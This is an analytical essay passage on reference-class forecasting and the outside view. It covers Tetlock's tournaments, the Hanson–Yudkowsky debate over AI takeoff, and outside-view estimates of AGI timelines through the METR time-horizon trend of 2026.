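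Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) proposed *similarity-based forecasting*, which keeps a broad class but gives more weight to the cases most like the new one. Suppose four past films earned $20 million, $30 million, $50 million and $200 million. An executive who remembers only the biggest hit would forecast $200 million, while the plain average is $75 million. If an expert weights the films by their similarity to the new one, at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% respectively, the forecast is $47 million.

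They examined private equity investments and found that an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. This supports using many cases instead of one or two memorable ones. It is weaker evidence for the weights, since a plain average of many cases would also avoid the executive's mistake. The weights also depend on expert judgment, so an executive who likes a script can decide that it resembles the hits.

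Zani and Adey have since proposed taking the weights from data instead. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the first study of this method found that it gave more certain and more conservative estimates. Neither certainty nor conservatism makes a forecast more accurate, though, and few people have tested the method.

### Base rates in forecasting tournaments

Some of the best evidence on how people use base rates comes from tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. Their Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a leader losing office by a certain date.

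In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner recommend starting with a comparison class and then adjusting for the details. In their example, a forecaster guessing whether a particular American family has a pet starts with the share of American households that have one, about 62%, and only then considers the family's house, jobs and children. Starting with the details is risky because people tend to stay too close to their first number.

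The project also ran an experiment on training. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by a modest 6% to 11% in each of four years, compared with an untrained control group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.178 and 0.188.

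Besides comparison classes, the training taught people to update their forecasts, use statistical models, review their mistakes and learn who held political power. The experiment tested the whole training together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from base rates. Chang and his colleagues called for research to separate the effects of the parts.

Karvetski and colleagues later analyzed forecasters' written explanations and found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often. This fits the idea that base rates help, but good forecasters differ from others in many ways, and some may write fuller explanations.

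A forecaster asked about a coup in Venezuela could use coups in Latin America, coups in oil states or coups during recessions, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Good forecasters did well in the tournaments despite this reference class problem, which is somewhat reassuring. But most tournament questions had close precedents, and they were settled within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

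### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia, had little or no relevant record to draw on. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether forecasts of advanced AI belonged in this category.

Their subject was a rapid AI *takeoff*, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can react. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson complained that almost everyone imagined the details of such an event and forgot how quickly errors accumulate when reasoning this way. He instead compared it with a few past transitions after which growth sped up, including the arrival of farming and industry.

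Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. It argues that someone who has watched many people sleep can predict how long another person will sleep, but should be less confident about a cat, and much less confident about whether death is like sleep. The character Plato objects that every software manager will now claim their project differs from other projects as much as a cat differs from a human. He is told that such managers are fools. But planners often make this claim, and Yudkowsky gave no way to tell when it is true.

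He did better that November, in a longer exchange of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He distinguished between three kinds of problem. When people understand each part of a problem precisely, they can calculate the result without precedents, as engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one. For problems with many causally similar precedents, such as ordinary projects, people should trust the outside view. For something really new, he recommended a "weak inside view", reasoning about causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments overwhelmingly favour one side.

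His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. He was willing to extrapolate it from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, so he thought it was no guide to what would happen once much faster minds took over the engineering. If engineers thought a million times faster, he expected progress to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much.

Hanson thought the contrast between surface similarity and deep causes was misleading. Whether something resembles a hammer depends on the question. Colour and texture don't affect how hard a hammer is to carry, but they matter if someone wants to hang it on a wall. Forecasters need useful abstractions, ways of grouping things that ignore some details and keep others. He preferred the ones growth economists use, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had mostly worked out his own, which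 few other people had tried.

Hanson also had a more specific comparison. In the 1960s, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools. The team developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be different, and Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing.

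Yudkowsky replied that people have to reason about causes before they can choose an abstraction. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin ten-foot pin has little of either but would be very annoying to carry. People notice that shape matters when they imagine trying to fit the pin into the kit. In the same way, putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class assumes most of Hanson's conclusion.

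Yudkowsky was right about this, and the olefin plant also illustrates it. But the outside view can still be useful after someone has chosen a class, because a record of 200 railways can surprise the person who chose it. Hanson's few transitions are much less able to do this, and he was fairly modest about them, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue.

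Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Even if faster minds would speed up progress, one AI would pull far ahead only if it improved much faster than rivals could copy it. Hanson argued that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions because information leaked more easily. The weak inside view gives only a rough conclusion about speed, which is not enough to judge how much such leaks would matter for AI.

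Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which a weak inside view and a surface extrapolation had conflicted, so his method had no track record.

### Modesty and reference class tennis

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky extended the argument to everyday beliefs. He opposed what he called modest epistemology, which means deferring by default to experts or an outside view on the grounds that most people who think they know better are wrong.

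Yudkowsky argued that whether to defer to experts depends on their incentives. It is very hard to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by correcting it. But someone who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight couldn't profit by fixing it, and the bank's officials lost little by being wrong. Yudkowsky had sided with the economists who criticised the bank, and he thought Japan's economic performance after the bank changed course supported them. He also described filling his home with more than a hundred bright bulbs when ordinary light boxes failed to relieve his wife's winter depression. It helped, and he had found no studies of anyone trying so much light.

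These examples show that an outsider can be right for good reasons, but not how often this happens, because an author choosing examples for a book has a strong incentive to leave out the failures.

The book also repeated a complaint Yudkowsky had made earlier, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, about *reference class tennis*, in which each side puts the same event into a different class and claims that the outside view supports its position. A blogger called taw had put the Singularity, a term Yudkowsky usually took to mean an intelligence explosion, in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson had put it in the class of growth transitions, which implied that another transition was quite likely. Neither could use his class to refute the other's. Hanson objected that he, at least, had never used his class to end the conversation,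 and had spent years discussing the details.

In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that if two people are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, neither has reason to favour their own answer just because it is theirs. Difficulty identifying the relevant experts doesn't make one's own opinion more reliable. Lewis also argued that people could still make discoveries if everyone deferred, because they can report and investigate what they would conclude on their own while betting on the consensus.

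Another reply is that every question in the forecasting tournaments also had many possible reference classes, yet reference class tennis didn't ruin the tournaments. This is a good answer for questions about coups and elections, but it is much less convincing for the Singularity, where the candidate classes lead to very different forecasts and nobody gets feedback on which to trust.

Modesty and Yudkowsky's approach are more similar in practice than they sound, because both require a judgment that is easy to get wrong in one's own favour. Someone following Lewis has to judge who the experts are, while someone following Yudkowsky has to judge whether the experts' incentives are bad enough to justify ignoring their views. Yudkowsky sensibly recommended testing one's judgment with frequent predictions and bets, although this works best on questions that resolve soon.

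### What people call the outside view

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argued that the phrase "outside view" was causing trouble. He recalled someone telling him that nobody had ever seen an AI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one had to use the outside view. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

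He listed things he had heard people call the outside view. Reference-class forecasting was one. Others were:

- extending a trend
- averaging several methods by intuition
- adjusting a forecast to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as experts in a survey
- distrusting claims that sound like science fiction
- starting from a hunch about how likely something is

One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the phrase "outside view" involved reference classes.

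Kokotajlo's main concern was that people used the evidence for reference-class forecasting to lend credibility to other methods. The experiments on students and the data on railways support using records of similar cases, but not adding ten years to an AI timeline because AI enthusiasts seem biased. Someone who makes that adjustment has chosen its size by intuition and has usually ignored biases in the other direction. The adjustment may still be good, but it needs its own evidence. Kokotajlo liked most of the methods on his list and wanted people to name the one they were using.

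Yudkowsky suggested a test for separating real reference classes from loose analogies. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The test works for students' essays, which closely resemble one another, but it works badly for a very mixed class. Animal brains and factories have so little in common that almost anything could join them and still pass. Kokotajlo's own standard also requires a large sample and a tight analogy, which would exclude such a class.

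Some readers thought he had gone too far. In a later review, Alex Altair argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes giving those up. Altair would have preferred to advise people to consider saying something more specific and to ask others what they mean. Another reader found the broad distinction useful because people look for patterns when they use the methods they call outside views, and for mechanisms when they use those they call inside views.

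Some of the looser methods can also be useful. A few years earlier, people had argued that AI had reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had each made similar claims about insect-level AI decades or years before. A handful of past judgments like these is a poor reference class by Kokotajlo's standard, but it was still a good reason to be suspicious of the argument.

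Kokotajlo accepted that Altair's milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. He thought the choice between them depended on whether banning the phrase improved conversations, and people reported different experiences. Yudkowsky worried that anyone who gave it up would just call the same arguments "reference-class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo thought even that would help, because it would prompt listeners to ask which class the speaker had used, and why.

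## Forecasting AI from past cases

Kahneman and Tversky thought that experts had to rely entirely on the details when there were no comparable past cases, as with a cure for leukaemia. They added that long-range forecasts always lack directly relevant records. AGI has both problems, since nobody has built it and most forecasts of it look decades ahead. Forecasters have still taken the outside view, using whatever past cases they could find.

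### Earlier predictions of AI

One possible reference class is earlier forecasts of human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level abilities. The dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 forecasts they counted as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. They concluded that the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

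That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016). The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how people arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

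AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* sorts an edited list of 65 predictions by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups had only 13 and 16 members, and people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to work on it, so the gap may be weak evidence of which group knows more.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive late in their own lifetimes, just in time to save them from death. The law seems to be wrong. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, older people should also predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait.

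They also argued that 15 predictions had already failed and that these looked much like the rest, so the rest were probably just as bad. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection bias here. Only predictions that were made early and expected AGI soon have had time to fail, while a prediction made in 1990 for 2060 is still open. In any case, every expired prediction of AGI will have failed until AGI arrives, just as every expired prediction of powered flight had failed by 1902, so a success rate of zero is consistent with both a technology that is impossible and one that is a year away.

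Forecasters predicted about as long a wait for AGI after 2000 as before, which suggests that they learned little from the intervening years. This isn't conclusive, because if AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a sensible forecaster would always expect the same wait. Past predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they contain very little information about when AGI will arrive.

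### Ambitious technologies

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from the viewpoint of someone who knew nothing about the state of AI except how long and how hard people had tried to build AGI without success. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

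His starting point was Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AI research began in 1956, so there were 64 real failures by the end of 2020, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of sixteen more failures is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

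65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. He kept the one imaginary success (he calls it a virtual success) but set it among 300 imaginary trials instead of two, which makes the first-year chance 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of sixteen more failures is:

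363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or about 96%

The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%. The result depends mostly on the 1/300, which Davidson chose with the help of four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Resulting chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
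| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

The conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least relevant class. He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant, but his list for that class has 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and no failures. He tried to allow for the missing failures in the conservative estimate. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

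A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model published by the research group Epoch AI, went further, objecting that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and calling the method useless. The first-year chance is indeed close to a guess, but the model is useful for showing how little the failures should change anyone's mind. Sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% can't justify that by the decades of failure alone. They must think that AGI looked extremely hard from the start.

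Calendar years don't measure how much research is done in them, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Such a field has about four trials a year. The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year, which implies about eleven trials. Faster growth also means more past failures, but these barely lower a chance that starts so small. The additional future trials have a larger effect, and the estimate rises from 4% to 8%.

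If a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, the estimate rises to about 15%, mainly because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending much more on it. Davidson combined the three versions using weights he set by intuition, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

By the end of 2026, the calendar-year version has six more years of failure and ten years left to run, so its estimate is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall from 4% comes from the shorter time remaining, since the chance for the next year has only moved from 1/364 to 1/370. The estimate would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. Davidson knew that his framework left out such evidence, and he intended its results as a starting point to update. The computing version's estimate does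 change with how much developers put in, but not with what their systems can do. Its conservative scenario had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

### Growth modes and the pace of research

Hanson's class of growth transitions, which he used against Yudkowsky, comes from Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady exponential growth. The figures are from his revision of 2000:

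| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

(The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. In Hanson's model, the move from farming to industry was still under way.)

Each growth mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next transition is similar, the economy will double about every two weeks. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see how this could happen, but a forecaster in the farming era would have found industrial growth just as fantastic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggested that human-level machine intelligence could produce the speed-up, though he added this step himself and did not derive it from the growth curves.

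The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also got a date of 2072 from the growth of animal brains, an earlier mode that lasted 16 doublings. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000. Output grew 37-fold, and an alternative model he liked less had predicted 35-fold. In that alternative, the next doubling time could be anything from a few weeks to four years.

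The whole pattern rests on two transitions between economic modes. Armstrong and Sotala suggested testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution depended on a historical accident, its date can't be part of a law about when revolutions come. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* agreed that there is very little information about the time between transitions, but thought the data still support a causal theory in which population and technology drive each other's growth. That is a better use of the data, though it is no longer purely an outside view. One could also extrapolate from the recent slow growth of rich economies instead of the long acceleration, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds no clear reason to prefer either.

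Hanson's other outside view leads to much later dates. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking researchers in 2012 who had spent twenty years in a field of AI how far that field had moved toward human-level ability in that time. Most of the early answers were 5% to 10%. At a constant rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, so he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

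He kept asking until 2017 and reached about 15 people. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies his arithmetic to their answers and to a larger survey from 2016:

| Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the field | 24 |

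Only eight people in the 2016 survey had been in their field for twenty years. Newer researchers may have been too impressed by recent results, or the older ones may have been averaging over a long slow period that had ended. Of the respondents, 67% said that progress was accelerating, which would greatly shorten the time remaining. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. It needs another 380 years at a constant speed, but only about 39 if its speed has been doubling every ten years and continues to do so.

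This is also why Hanson's two outside views disagree. With his growth modes, he assumes that history speeds up in sudden jumps and that another jump is due, while with his survey he assumes that research continues at its past speed. The two views also measure different things, because something other than AI research, such as computer emulations of human brains, could start the next growth mode. Hanson seems to have relied on slow trends for the date and on the growth modes for what follows. In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, and expected the economy to double every few months or faster after that. This fits his finding that growth modes are better for predicting speed than timing, but someone still had to choose which outside view to use for each question.

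### Sudden jumps in technology

A larger set of cases bears on whether AI will improve suddenly. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives relative to their weight. It looked for single advances equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one metre a year, for example, a new record 100 metres higher would qualify. Ten events clearly passed this threshold, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

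This works out at about one large jump per trend every thousand years. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. So a forecaster should start out doubtful that any particular measure of AI ability will make a century's worth of progress in one step, although there are so many measures that a jump in at least one of them is fairly likely. The study is much weaker evidence about how soon AGI will arrive, because a trend can reach that point very quickly without a jump.

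### Electricity and nuclear weapons

Some people compare AI with a single earlier technology instead of a reference class. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly compares it with electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades for similar reasons. Even if AI systems improve quickly, people still have to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to change how they operate.

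The comparison is useful for thinking about hospitals and factories. It is weaker for software that people can use on computers they already own, and for a technology that could help improve itself, which electricity never did. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that an AI company can use its own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them. If this speeds up research a lot, slow adoption elsewhere won't hold back the systems' abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also needs experiments and contact with the real world, which take time, but the history of electric motors can't show which side is right.

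If AI instead follows the path of nuclear weapons, a few powerful actors might control a dangerous technology while inspectors watch them. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspections work for nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, but anyone who has a trained model's files can easily copy them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading, and would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

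A single analogy can draw attention to a mechanism, such as slow reorganisation or scarce materials, but it can't supply a base rate because it has no distribution of outcomes.

### The record to December 2026

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, but some shorter-range AI forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, and subject experts predicted developments in AI and other fields. The institute scored the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems achieved one in July 2025. Across this question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave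 an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the forecasters with the best general record did worse than the other group, although the two were about equally accurate across all subjects in the tournament. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and scores on them probably rose for the same reasons. The accuracy results also don't show how people made their forecasts, so they can't prove that using base rates caused the errors.

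The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Their definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Their errors on benchmarks give reason to suspect that 13% is too low, but passing a test is much easier than replacing all labour, and nobody has checked superforecasters' accuracy over such a long period.

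People who extended recent trends did better, although they still often underestimated progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the systems complete half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR found that it had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR's report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR had introduced harder tasks in the meantime. Earlier in 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, which were still slightly too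 long.

This record has changed which forecasts look cautious. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, noted that people used to dismiss human-level AI within a few decades as speculation and ask for solid evidence such as clear trends. He has some sympathy with that attitude, but no longer thinks it favours long timelines. A commenter replied that anyone could extend a few years of Tesla's growth until the company took over the world economy, but people don't because they understand what will stop it. On this view, a chart of AI's growth is useless without a reason to expect the growth to continue.

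The commenter is right that a trend needs support from outside the chart, but that support need not be a causal explanation. A forecaster could collect many exponential trends that had lasted as long as METR's and count how many continued for another two or five years. That would be an outside view, but extending METR's trend by itself is not, because it uses the history of only one case. Kokotajlo was therefore right to list it separately from reference-class forecasting. Armstrong and Sotala made the same distinction in 2012, when they classed Moore's law as a trend and reserved "outside view" for arguments that gather many such examples.

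AI Impacts' 38 trends are the closest thing to a record of how long steady growth lasts, but the researchers counted sudden jumps instead. Even with a better record, forecasters would have to decide what time horizon amounts to AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a system that can do a month of programming may still fail at other work that people find easy. Past trends can't supply that threshold, so any AGI date based on METR's measurements also depends on an inside view of what the remaining work requires.
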